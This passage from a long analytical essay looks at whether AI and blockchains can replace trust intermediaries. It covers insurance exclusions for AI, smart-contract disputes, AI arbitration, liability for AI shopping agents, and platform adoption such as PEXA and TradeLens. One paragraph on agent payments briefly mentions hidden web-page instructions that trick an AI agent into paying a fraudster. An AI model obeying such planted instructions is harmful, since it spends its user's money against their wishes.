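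Insurers worry about errors that repeat across many cases. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could approve a whole faulty batch and cause thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little experience to help them estimate how often this will happen. Lawsuits about AI have multiplied, but most concern copyright, patents, privacy, discrimination or what companies told their investors, so insurers can learn little from them about how often an AI system overlooks a mortgage.

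In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced what it called an absolute AI exclusion, which removes cover for claims that result from almost any use of AI. It applies to errors and omissions insurance, among other types. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the Financial Times.

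In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. These drew much attention but are less relevant than Berkley's exclusion to trust intermediaries such as notaries and escrow agents. They apply to general liability insurance and exclude bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation in advertising. A buyer who discovers an old mortgage has suffered a purely financial loss, which would normally fall under errors and omissions insurance.

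Insurers have sought permission to use AI exclusions more often than they are known to have applied them. LaPorte's guest column *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026) says that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer adds it to a customer's policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an executive at the company behind the standard exclusion wording did not know how many insurers were adopting it. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected some form of exclusion to spread rapidly to most types of cover, but thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead.

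By autumn the market was still divided. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading in general liability and errors and omissions insurance.

Some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. In October 2026 the start-up Harbor raised $10 million. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor plans to monitor the AI agents a company uses, block bad decisions and cover the remaining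 risk with its own money. Blocking errors could be worth more than the insurance, but $10 million would cover only a fifth of the cost of the bad year in the invented example.

AI exclusions in insurance policies have little effect on a homeowner with title insurance, because the insurer has to pay for a covered defect no matter how it searched the records. But a notary, escrow agent or auditor whose own policy excludes AI would have to pay for an AI mistake personally or from the firm's funds. That gives them a reason to avoid AI, or to have a person check its work so thoroughly that much of the saving is lost.

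### Could an AI company be the guarantor?

An AI company could respond by guaranteeing its system's results with its own money. If the system makes fewer mistakes than people, the company should be able to charge less for the guarantee than an insurer that distrusts AI would. The company would also know its error rates better than any outsider and have a strong reason to reduce them.

Several technology companies could afford the capital, since they hold more in cash than the entire American title insurance industry holds in surplus and claims reserves. At the end of 2025, the industry's surplus, meaning its assets minus its liabilities, was $5.8 billion by NAIC's count. ALTA's *2025 Full-year Title Insurance Industry Market Share Executive Summary* (2026) puts it at just over $5 billion, plus $5.7 billion in reserves for claims.

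Doma shows that the arrangement is legally possible in the United States. It owned a title insurer licensed in 48 states, so the company that built the algorithm also covered losses from its mistakes. Regulators limited how much the insurer could pay its parent, and $57.9 million had to stay in the insurer unless they agreed otherwise. Such limits make a guarantee believable, because a claim on a house can arrive years after the sale. A software company that merely promised to pay could spend the money or go bankrupt in the meantime.

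Shared errors are a greater obstacle for an AI developer than for an ordinary insurer. If a developer guaranteed all its customers' work, a serious flaw in its model could bring claims from all of them at once. Many would also stop using the model, so the developer would lose income just when it needed money to pay claims. A title insurer that buys AI tools from several suppliers would be less exposed. The developer could lower its risk with reinsurance and a separately funded subsidiary, but it would then be structured much like a title insurer and would take over the existing companies' role as intermediaries rather than eliminate it.

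The law decides who is liable when a notary or auditor makes a mistake. An AI company could agree to reimburse a German notary for its software's mistakes, but the buyers would still have their claim against the notary. For audits, an extra guarantee could cover losses above the legal cap, but it would be very expensive if the audited company were as large as Wirecard.

AI companies usually offer their customers far less protection than this. Their standard terms tend to limit what they owe for mistakes to roughly the fees a customer has recently paid. In the invented example, a company that had paid an AI supplier $100 for a single check would recover about $100 of a $50,000 loss.

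## Who settles disputes and undoes mistakes?

A guarantee pays out only after someone has decided that a mistake occurred. The injured party may also want something other than money, such as getting a house back or having a payment cancelled. Smart contracts can prevent disputes over very simple deals by executing automatically. Their supporters hoped they would prevent most disputes, but most contracts leave some questions open for somebody to answer later.

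### Why contracts leave gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. The German couple's contract probably covers late payment, but not the discovery of an unexploded wartime bomb under the lawn the day before they move in. Nobody could think of every such event, and trying to list them all would take more effort than it is worth.

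Someone therefore has to fill the gap afterwards, which Arruñada describes as finding out what has happened and working out what the parties would have agreed if they had thought of it. If one party has the right to decide, it will probably decide in its own favour. If both must agree, either can hold out for a better deal. So contracts often leave the question to a judge, who knows less about the business than the parties but has no stake in the answer.

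Code can make terms more precise, but it also introduces programming errors and doesn't reduce the number of unforeseen events. Automatic execution can do harm because people are sometimes better off breaking a contract. If a caterer's kitchen floods, both sides may prefer a refund to a dinner that costs ten times the agreed price to produce. A program that enforces the original terms would prevent them from choosing the refund.

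### A dispute over a camera

Suppose Ines buys a used camera from Tom for $900. They have never met, so she pays into a smart contract that will release the money to Tom when the courier's system reports delivery. The parcel arrives, and a minute later Tom has his money. That evening Ines finds the shutter is jammed. She says Tom sold her a defective camera, and Tom says it worked when he packed it, so she must have dropped it.

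The program worked correctly. Its only input was a signal that a parcel had reached an address, but the dispute is about what was in it. A different rule would shift the risk to someone else. If the program pays Tom on delivery, he can send a broken camera or a brick. If it refunds Ines whenever she complains, she can keep a working camera and get her money back. If it holds the money until both agree, the more stubborn person has the advantage.

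Some designers have tried to replace the judge with financial incentives. In a simple scheme, Ines and Tom each add a $900 deposit, and the program destroys all the money unless they agree. Both then have a strong reason to settle, but not necessarily on fair terms. Ines would lose $1,800 by refusing to give in and only $900 by accepting the broken camera. Arruñada, who discusses a more refined mechanism by the economist Joshua Gans, points out that schemes of this type never became widespread before blockchains, and doubts that this was for lack of a program nobody could stop.

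The usual solution is to add a third person. Ines, Tom and a moderator each hold a digital key, and any two keys can release the money. If the sale goes well, Ines and Tom sign without the moderator. If they disagree, the moderator looks at the photographs and messages, perhaps asks a repair shop for an opinion, and signs with one of them. The moderator cannot take the money alone, but could do so together with Tom. The moderator has less power than an escrow agent who holds all the money, but more discretion than a Californian escrow agent, who would leave the decision to a court.

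### Court orders, deaths and lost keys

Other problems arise even when the original deal was clear. A country could represent houses as tokens on an immutable public ledger, and its law could treat whoever holds a token as the owner of the house.

A divorce court awards a house to Maria, but only her former husband has the private key needed to transfer it. Konashevych writes that a blockchain in its pure form leaves no practical way to enforce such a judgment, because nobody else can make the transfer. The court can fine or jail the husband until he signs, but that will not help if he has left the country. The programmers could give a court or registry an override key. The issuers of the largest stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, have a similar power and use it to freeze tokens when courts or the police ask. Whoever held an override key for houses could take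 anyone's house, so owners would have to trust that holder much as they now trust the registry.

Inheritance causes the opposite problem, because too many people may be able to act. If an owner dies and leaves the key in a desk drawer, the first child to find it can transfer the house, and the transfer will look valid. A program could pass the house to a named heir if the owner fails to check in for a year. But the owner might be in a coma, the will might be forged, or creditors might have a prior claim. A probate court, or in some countries a notary, deals with these questions today.

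If an owner loses the key that controls a house's token, nobody can sell the house. Owners could name five friends in advance, any three of whom could move the token to a new key. But those friends would have to recognise a genuine request, and they could conspire to take the house. Alternatively, the registry could void the old token and issue a new one, but buyers would then have to check with the registry before trusting the ledger.

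These remedies can work, and most would be better than leaving a house stuck forever. But each gives some person or office the power to overrule the ledger or decide which entries count.

### The DAO

The best-known test of automatic enforcement took place on Ethereum, a public blockchain built to run smart contracts. The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and were supposed to vote on which projects to support. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any explanation of it in ordinary language.

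In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance, so the attacker's own program could request the same money repeatedly. By Arruñada's account, the fund had raised up to $250 million, and the attacker took about $60 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was a legitimate use of the code, and the fund's own terms gave that argument some support.

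The fund's rules delayed the attacker's access to the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a new version of the software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. An informal vote favoured the change, although holders of only a small share of all ether took part. Most users installed the new version in July. The others kept the old ledger, which did not reverse the theft, and it survives as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

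Even the supporters of the old ledger thought the attacker should be punished. Arruñada quotes one of its lead developers, who wanted victims of financial crime to seek "legal recourse" through the normal channels. They expected the courts to deal with the theft, while the other side reversed it by changing the software.

The episode shows that people can undo entries on a public blockchain if enough of them agree. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so a large part of the community had an interest in the outcome. But thousands of computer operators are unlikely to change their software because one homeowner has lost a house to a forger. The procedure also had no independent judge, and many of those who decided had money in the fund.

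### Paid moderators and token-holding juries

OpenBazaar, an online marketplace launched in 2016, was designed to let buyers and sellers deal directly and pay in cryptocurrency, without a company like eBay in the middle. Its designers still thought buyers would want someone to turn to, so they provided for moderators, who held the third key in sales like Ines and Tom's. Moderators advertised their terms and typically took a percentage of the price if they had to settle a dispute. The company that developed OpenBazaar ran out of money and shut down its services in early 2021. The marketplace never attracted many users, so we can learn little from its failure about how well moderators settled disputes.

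Kleros, which started on Ethereum in 2018, replaces the single moderator with a jury. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's own tokens, and software draws a few of them at random for each case. A larger deposit raises the chance of being drawn. The jurors read the evidence online and vote. Those in the majority earn a fee and some of the tokens deposited by those in the minority. A losing party can pay for an appeal to a larger jury.

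The system pays jurors for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. In theory, each juror will vote for the right answer because the others are most likely to choose it. But a juror who spots a subtle sign that Ines's photograph is fake has a financial reason to ignore it if the others will probably miss it.

Kleros had handled more than a thousand disputes by 2023. Many were about entries in online lists, such as whether a digital token met the rules for listing or whether a video showed a real person. A thousand disputes is a fair number for an experiment, but commercial systems handle far more. Colin Rule, who ran eBay and PayPal's system until 2011, said it handled about 60 million disputes a year, most of which software resolved without an employee's help.

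One Kleros case did concern real estate. A landlord and a tenant in Mexico had agreed to settle disputes through an ordinary arbitrator, who would put the question to Kleros jurors. When the tenant stopped paying rent, the jurors decided for the landlord, and the arbitrator incorporated their decision into a formal award. A court in the state of Jalisco enforced the award in 2021, so the jurors' decision had legal force only through the arbitrator and the court.

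Established institutions have since entered this market. In July, the American Arbitration Association announced a panel for disputes over contracts that early enthusiasts said would make judges and arbitrators unnecessary (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026).

### The AI arbitrator

Unlike a smart contract, an AI system can read Ines and Tom's messages, weigh their arguments and interpret a vague clause, so it is worth considering as both judge and clerk.

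Among the large institutions, the American Arbitration Association has gone furthest in using AI to decide disputes. Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties agree to accept a decision, called an award, from someone they have chosen. On 3 November 2025 the association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes, according to the lawyer Sinnott. It handles only two-party cases decided on documents alone, without witnesses, and both parties must opt in. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's past decisions.

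The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the AI system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then identifies and analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the issues and comment on the analysis. Finally, the system drafts an award, and the human arbitrator revises and issues it.

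The parties see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an essay by a supporter, mentions the fear that arbitrators will simply approve the draft, but says they will probably be especially careful because they are part of an important experiment. The association could test this by publishing how often its arbitrators change the draft.

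There are few results so far. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the large law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Once a dispute has begun, a party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster procedure. The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, had said that requests to use the tool were flooding in, but a request from one party is not enough to start a case.

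The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, and attributes at least part of this to "early results". But Quinn Emanuel quoted the same figures in the May article that reported no award as of March, so they are better read as projections. The association also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a time saving of 40 to 50 per cent (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

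### Does AI decide well?

The AI arbitrator has too short a record to show whether it decides well, and its training makes this harder to judge. *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a Californian bill on AI in legal work, describes the system as trained to predict how a human would have ruled. Such a system could be more consistent than a group of human arbitrators, but it could also copy their mistakes, and testing how often it agrees with them would not reveal this.

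Generative AI is known to invent legal sources. The committee cites a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions in which AI had made something up, most often a citation. The count leaves out cases in which people used AI without trouble, so it is not an error rate. Checking whether a cited case exists is also fairly easy.

Disputed facts are harder to check. In Ines and Tom's dispute, the rule is simple, since a seller must not send a broken camera, but it is hard to find out who broke it. An AI system could notice that a photograph is older than Ines claims, but without such a clue it would have to guess, as a human moderator would.

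### Good decisions and enforceable decisions

A correct decision is of little use to the winner if the loser ignores it. Arbitration helps because courts will enforce an award without rehearing the case. They do check how the arbitrator reached the award, and a recent Canadian case shows that this check is separate from the quality of the outcome.

The operator of a residential care centre in Quebec claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the operator had missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal source in the award had been invented by AI. The arbitrator said he had reached and written the decision himself, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls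 this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

The operator also argued that the award got the law on deadlines wrong, but the court rejected that argument because an error of law is not a ground for annulment. A human arbitrator's award can therefore stand even if it is legally mistaken. The court annulled this award, though its conclusion may have been right, because it held that the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen. The court did not ban AI assistance, and Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the award might have survived if the arbitrator had verified the sources or if they had been marginal to the reasoning.

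The Quebec parties had not agreed to let AI decide. Whether courts would enforce an AI award if both parties wanted one depends on the country:

- In France, the code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, so an award by software alone would be open to annulment.
- In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that enforcement would still be questionable if no human signed off on the award. A Californian case about an arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT might have clarified the law, but the court dismissed it in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.
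- In California, a new law forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI from 1 January 2027, according to Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the American Arbitration Association opposed the California bill unless it was amended. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, warned that an earlier draft would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. The wording Carolino reports still bans delegating any part of the decision. A court may have to decide whether an arbitrator who edits an AI draft has delegated part of the decision. The law could also conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, since the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the basic features of arbitration.

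Parties who want a machine to decide can also give it control of the money. If an AI system held the third key in the camera sale, it could refund Ines within minutes, and she would not need a court to enforce the decision. eBay's system worked similarly, because the company could reverse payments itself. This is the easiest place for AI to replace a human decision-maker, but it works only for assets that software can move, and only up to the amount held. An AI system cannot evict a tenant, and Tom could still sue Ines if he thought the decision was wrong.

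### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

AI agents that shop and pay on people's behalf create a new type of mistake. Suppose Ines asks an agent to order two ink cartridges and it orders twenty. The seller delivers all twenty and the card company pays for them, so the only error is the agent's.

American contract law probably binds Ines to the purchase. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule is meant for someone who types 20 instead of 2, and does not clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's own software.

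Payment law gives customers more protection, but mainly against theft. If a stranger uses Ines's credit card, federal law limits her loss to $50. She can also dispute a charge if the seller sends something other than what she ordered. Neither rule fits the cartridges, because she let the agent use the card and the seller sent what the agent ordered. For debit card payments and other electronic transfers, a payment does not normally count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it. That rule refers to a person, so it is uncertain how it applies to software.

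The uncertainty matters more when criminals are involved. A web page can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into paying a fraudster. Ines allowed the agent to make payments, but not that one, and her bank could argue that she took the risk. If the agent asks her to confirm each payment on her phone, she could stop a fraudulent one, but if she approves it without reading, her approval becomes evidence that she authorised it.

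European consumers have a simpler remedy for the cartridges. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether the buyer or the agent made the mistake. They may have to pay for the return, and the right does not cover train tickets, hotel bookings for fixed dates or goods made to order. European banks must also promptly refund unauthorised payments, but if a transfer went to the account number the customer supplied, the bank does not have to refund it and must only make a reasonable effort to recover the money.

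Technology companies are trying to make these disputes easier to decide. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users digitally sign a record of what their agent may buy. If Ines had signed for "two cartridges", the record would show that the agent had exceeded its instructions. The card company or a court would still have to decide whether the seller, the agent's developer or Ines should bear the cost.

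Other systems let agents pay in stablecoins, which suits small, fast purchases from websites. No card company can reverse these payments. If the agent sends money to the wrong address, Ines can ask for it back or go to court. She may need a court order or help from the police to get the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the tokens before the recipient spends them.

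## Why was it hard to get everyone to switch?

A signed record of what an AI agent may buy is of little use unless the shop, the card company and the bank all accept it. The blockchain land registries had the same problem. A shared system is worth using only when most parties to a transaction use it, and until then each has to run it alongside the old one.

### Six parties to one sale

The Swedish trial connected six parties: the buyer, the seller, their two banks, the estate agent and the land registry. If each party independently had an 80 per cent chance of adopting a new system, all six would adopt it in only about 26 per cent of sales (0.8⁶), and the system could handle only those sales from start to finish. To handle 90 per cent of sales, it would need each party to have about a 98 per cent chance of adopting it.

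The result is only slightly better for a firm that has already joined, since it still needs the other five, and all five take part in only 33 per cent of its sales. In an invented example, an estate agent handles 100 sales a year, saves $100 on each one that is fully electronic, and pays $5,000 a year to run the second system. The agent saves $3,300 on 33 sales, which leaves a net loss of $1,700. If everyone else joined, the agent would gain $5,000.

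The estate agent breaks even when each of the others has about an 87% chance of adopting. Firms have a reason to join above that level and to leave below it, and each departure makes the system less useful to those who stay. A system can therefore fail even though everyone would be better off if they all switched.

Real decisions are not independent. A few large banks take part in most house sales, so one bank's choice affects thousands of sales. If adopters mostly deal with other adopters, for example because a whole city switches at once, far more than 26 per cent of sales could be electronic, up to a limit of 80 per cent. Expectations can also lower the share, to zero if every party waits for the others to join first.

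A mandate, meaning a legal duty to use the system, raises the probability of taking part to 1 for each party it binds. If the law binds the banks, the estate agent and the registry, only the buyer and seller still have a choice, and all six take part in 64 per cent of sales. If it binds everyone, all six take part in every sale, and nobody has to pay for a second system.

### How Australia switched

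PEXA, Australia's conventional electronic platform for property transfers, shows that coordination can succeed. Before PEXA, the parties' representatives usually met in person to exchange cheques for documents, and someone then took the papers to the land registry. Lawyers, banks and conveyancers (specialists in property transfers) now do all this online.

Parliament of Australia's *History and current regulatory framework* traces the project to 2005, when state and territory governments set up an office to develop a national system. Individual states had already tried and failed to build their own. PEXA blamed this largely on users who worked in several states and would not go digital without a single national platform. Several states founded PEXA in 2010, and the four largest banks became shareholders a year later, which gave the most important users a stake in its success. The first transactions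 followed in 2013.

The mandates came later, starting with Victoria in 2016, followed by South Australia in 2017, Western Australia in 2018, New South Wales in 2019 and Queensland in 2023. According to the NSW Productivity and Equality Commission's *eConveyancing market study* (2024), the mandates led to a surge in electronic transactions. Victoria and South Australia first required electronic lodgment for simpler filings, such as the removal of a repaid mortgage, and later for sales. This order makes sense given the arithmetic above, because a filing that needs only one or two parties can work before most others have joined.

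The Office of the Registrar-General's *Future of eConveyancing in South Australia* summarises a 2018 consultation with 27 conveyancers, lawyers, industry bodies and others. They complained about running paper and electronic procedures side by side, and about colleagues who forced them back to paper by not joining the electronic system. Many did not plan to reorganise their businesses until the government set a date. Most supported a wider mandate, including some who disliked PEXA. The sample was small, and it may have attracted supporters because PEXA had forwarded the invitation to many people. Still, the complaints match the estate agent's problem in the invented example.

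PEXA's volume grew from about 800,000 transactions in 2017–18 to 3.95 million in 2024–25, according to IPART's *Electronic Lodgment Network Operator service fees* (2026), a draft report by the pricing regulator of New South Wales. In its results for the year to June 2026, PEXA (2026) reported a 90 per cent share of the whole market, including paper. In New South Wales and Victoria, almost all transactions are now electronic.

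PEXA has found it harder to repeat this in Britain, where it launched a remortgage service in 2022 and no law requires anyone to use it. NatWest, a large bank, put its remortgage service on the platform in March 2026. Winning over more lenders and conveyancers was still a priority for PEXA for the following year, and its international business had an operating loss of A$41 million. Britain is only a rough comparison, because its property law is different and the platform is nine years younger there. PEXA was still fairly small in Australia five years after its launch.

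### Which intermediaries did PEXA remove?

Lawyers and conveyancers still represent buyers and sellers, banks still lend, and the land registries still register the new owner. PEXA changed how they exchange money and documents.

The clearest threat was to settlement agents, whom conveyancers paid to attend the exchange of cheques and documents on their behalf. In the 2018 South Australian consultation, people expected the mandate to make businesses that depended on this work redundant. Conveyancers outside the city already welcomed the chance to manage without an agent. These were expectations rather than recorded job losses, but they seem plausible because the meetings that agents were paid to attend no longer take place.

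PEXA was also a new intermediary. In a typical New South Wales sale with two banks, the four users together pay PEXA about A$420. IPART found that PEXA earned more than it needed to cover its costs and a reasonable return, and proposed cutting its regulated revenue by about 20 per cent. In a 2018 study, Deloitte Access Economics estimated the productivity gains from electronic conveyancing at A$89 million a year. The NSW Productivity and Equality Commission concluded that the gains had probably gone to the platform as profit and to conveyancers as saved time, with little benefit to home buyers and sellers.

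The cost of building the platform is disputed. PEXA claims A$182 million but gives no detailed breakdown. The engineering consultancy AECOM estimated in 2019 that an efficient platform would cost about A$5.6 million. If AECOM was even roughly right, the cost of software was not the main obstacle to a national system.

PEXA's only competitor, Sympli, has had a working platform since 2018 but handled just 33,900 transactions in 2024–25, fewer than one for every hundred on PEXA. All parties to a sale must use the same platform, so a conveyancer who prefers Sympli can use it only if the others agree to.

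Nearly everyone in Australia had moved to one platform, and governments tried to make room for a second by requiring the two to exchange data. They planned the first linked transaction for the end of 2021, but it took place in September 2023. In the meantime, PEXA withdrew from the technical working groups for six months. The states' land registrars paused the programme in 2024 after banks raised concerns, and ministers dropped it in March 2026, noting that the banks had no incentive to take part.

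### The stock exchange's abandoned ledger

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), which sold its 49 per cent stake in Sympli for a nominal sum in 2026, had an even more expensive failure of its own. In December 2017 it announced that it would replace CHESS, the ageing system that records who owns shares and exchanges them for money after each trade. The replacement would be a distributed ledger, a shared database related to blockchains.

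According to the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, ASX planned to launch the new system in April 2021, then postponed it to April 2023. In February 2022 it told investors that the project was on track. Nine months later it halted the work, after a review by the consultancy Accenture found that the software was only 63 per cent complete and that nobody could say when it would be ready. On 17 November, ASX (2022) announced a write-off of A$245–255 million before tax.

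The exchange's customers lost money too. Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project* cites an estimate that trading firms had spent around A$100 million preparing their own systems. A stockbrokers' association reached a figure of A$69 million from a survey that a third of its members answered.

Most of the causes were technical. PostTrade 360° reports that Accenture identified four in the design: processing delays, trouble handling many operations at once, trouble processing them in large batches, and other technical constraints. Accenture also questioned the purpose of the consensus layer, the part of a distributed ledger that lets several computers agree on new entries. The ASX was the market's central operator, so it was unclear who else needed to agree. Konashevych made a similar complaint about permissioned land registries.

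Management made things worse because the exchange and its supplier, the American company Digital Asset, worked so separately that they had different views of how far the project had got.

Persuading people to join was less of a problem than in a house sale, because the ASX could have switched CHESS off and left brokers no alternative. But all the brokers would have had to switch at the same time, so every new launch date upset the whole market's plans. Users' requests for extra functions also contributed to the delays. The need to switch everyone together made the failure more expensive, but the software would not have been ready even if every broker had wanted to use it. In November 2023 the ASX said it would base the replacement on an existing product instead.

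### A shipping platform without enough users

TradeLens is a better example of a coordination failure. IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced this blockchain platform in 2018. They meant it to replace much of the paperwork that comes with a shipping container by letting shipping lines, ports, customs offices and cargo owners share documents and tracking data.

Many observers doubted that Maersk's competitors would join TradeLens, a platform that Maersk partly controlled, according to Ledger Insights' *IBM, Maersk shutter shipping blockchain TradeLens*. Two of the largest, MSC and CMA CGM, joined in 2019 anyway. They had connected their systems by October 2020, according to IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020).

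In late November 2022, less than two weeks after the ASX halted its project, Maersk announced that TradeLens would close by the end of March 2023. Splash247's *Maersk and IBM fold TradeLens* quotes Maersk's Rotem Hershko as saying that the partners had built "a viable platform" but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration". As a result, the business had not become commercially viable. No public figure is known for what TradeLens cost.

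Hershko had an interest in blaming the industry instead of the product. Tech Monitor mentions problems with privacy and with handling large volumes, but also IBM's claim that the platform cut documentation costs by about 20 per cent and shipping times by up to 40 per cent. If those savings had been typical, more companies would probably have paid for the platform. But a company that saved 20 per cent on documentation for its TradeLens shipments and still had to process the rest the old way may have gained very little overall, like the estate agent who could use the new system for only a third of sales.

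Australian registrars could refuse paper, and the ASX could have closed CHESS, but nobody could order the world's ports, customs offices and shipping lines to use TradeLens.

### Tools that one firm can adopt alone

A Californian escrow company can use an AI agent without anyone else having to switch. The agent can work with ordinary PDFs, emails and the company's existing software, and the seller's lender may not know that an AI agent wrote the emails it receives.

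If the escrow company has an 80 per cent chance of adopting the agent, the chance that it uses the agent in a given sale is also 80 per cent, whatever the other five parties do. With the estate agent's numbers, a tool that saves $100 on each of 100 sales saves $10,000 a year for a cost of $5,000. Even at $60 per sale, it would pay for itself in the first year. The company can also try the agent on ten files and drop it if it makes too many mistakes, whereas a trial of a shared ledger takes months of negotiation before the first file.

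The coordination barrier that stopped TradeLens is therefore a weak reason to expect AI tools to fail, but it still limits what they can achieve. An AI agent can write to a lender in seconds, but if the lender takes a week to reply, the sale is held up for a week. A firm acting alone can automate its own tasks but cannot redesign the whole sale.

### Agents that need others to trust them

Coordination becomes more important when an agent has to act on someone else's system. Many websites try to block automated visitors because much of that traffic comes from spammers and thieves. A bank that receives a request for a customer's mortgage balance has to know whose agent sent the request and what the customer has allowed the agent to do. A digital signature can establish both, but only if the bank recognises the signature and trusts whoever issued it.

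In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, announced work on common standards for purchases by AI agents. The alliance is best known for passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or face scan instead of a password. One of its working groups deals with how agents prove their identity and another with how they pay. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group.

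Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol to the alliance so that no single company would control it. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it had developed with Google to let users authorise and limit what their agents do. Google also released version 0.2 of its protocol, which covers purchases an agent makes while its user is absent. These purchases are harder to handle because nobody is there to confirm the payment, and they make it more pressing to decide who is liable for a mistake.

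These standards were still in their early stages in 2026. The FIDO Alliance planned to review and develop the contributions, and it was in contact with other standards bodies to keep competing efforts compatible. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, for instance, had published a separate protocol for purchases by agents in September 2025. The support of Google, Mastercard and Visa strongly suggests that large companies want a standard, but it is weak evidence that many shops and banks already accept payments under one.

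The payment standards have two advantages over TradeLens. Competitors have less to fear from a protocol owned by an industry association than from a platform partly owned by Maersk. The card networks also set rules for the banks and shops that take their cards, so they could require support for agents' signatures, much as the Australian registrars required electronic filing. They might then become as hard to avoid as PEXA.

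A standard for card payments would not by itself let an agent obtain a mortgage balance or file a deed. Lenders and land registries would also have to accept the agent's credentials, and Swedish law would still require the seller's signature in ink. Until lenders and registries accept those credentials, the homeowner can log in and give the documents to the agent. This is slower, but the agent can still do the rest of the work, whereas a blockchain sale could have to be done entirely on paper if one party were missing.

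## Which earlier forecasts of disappearing intermediaries came true?

In the mid-1990s, many writers expected the internet to remove shops, travel agents and brokers, much as others later expected blockchains to remove notaries. Enough time has passed to check the internet forecasts, so they can serve as a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting probability for a new forecast. The cases are only loosely similar, because travel agents and estate agents mostly help people find things, whereas notaries and auditors mostly check things.

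### The 1995 debate

Benjamin and Wigand (1995), in *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*, expected online markets to reach consumers' homes, most likely within ten years. They wrote that "all intermediaries between the manufacturer and the consumer may be threatened". They based this on transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding each other, agreeing on terms and completing a deal. If the internet reduced these costs enough, nobody would need to pay a wholesaler or a shop. Rensmann and Klein (2011), in *Sarkar, Butler & Steinfield (1995) “Intermediaries and Cybermediaries” Revisited*, report that in Benjamin and Wigand's example the price of a shirt could fall by more than 60 per cent.

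In the same year, Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield (1995) replied in *Intermediaries and Cybermediaries* that intermediaries could use the internet too. In an invented example, booking a hotel room directly costs $40 in phone calls and wasted time, and booking through an agent costs $15. The internet cuts the direct cost to $5, which makes booking directly cheaper than using the agent. But if booking through a website that compares a thousand hotels costs $2, the traveller will use the website, which is also an intermediary.

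Sarkar and colleagues compared the costs of direct and mediated trades before and after the internet, which gives four possible outcomes: a direct trade can stay direct or gain an intermediary, and a mediated trade can keep its intermediary or lose it. They expected many new online intermediaries, which they called "cybermediaries", and thought the traditional ones would probably get stronger too. Rensmann and Klein object that the model does not explain which outcome to expect in which market, and this gap also makes the model hard to disprove.

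An early study by Bailey and Bakos, *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries*, looked at thirteen firms that traded online and found that markets did not necessarily lose their intermediaries.

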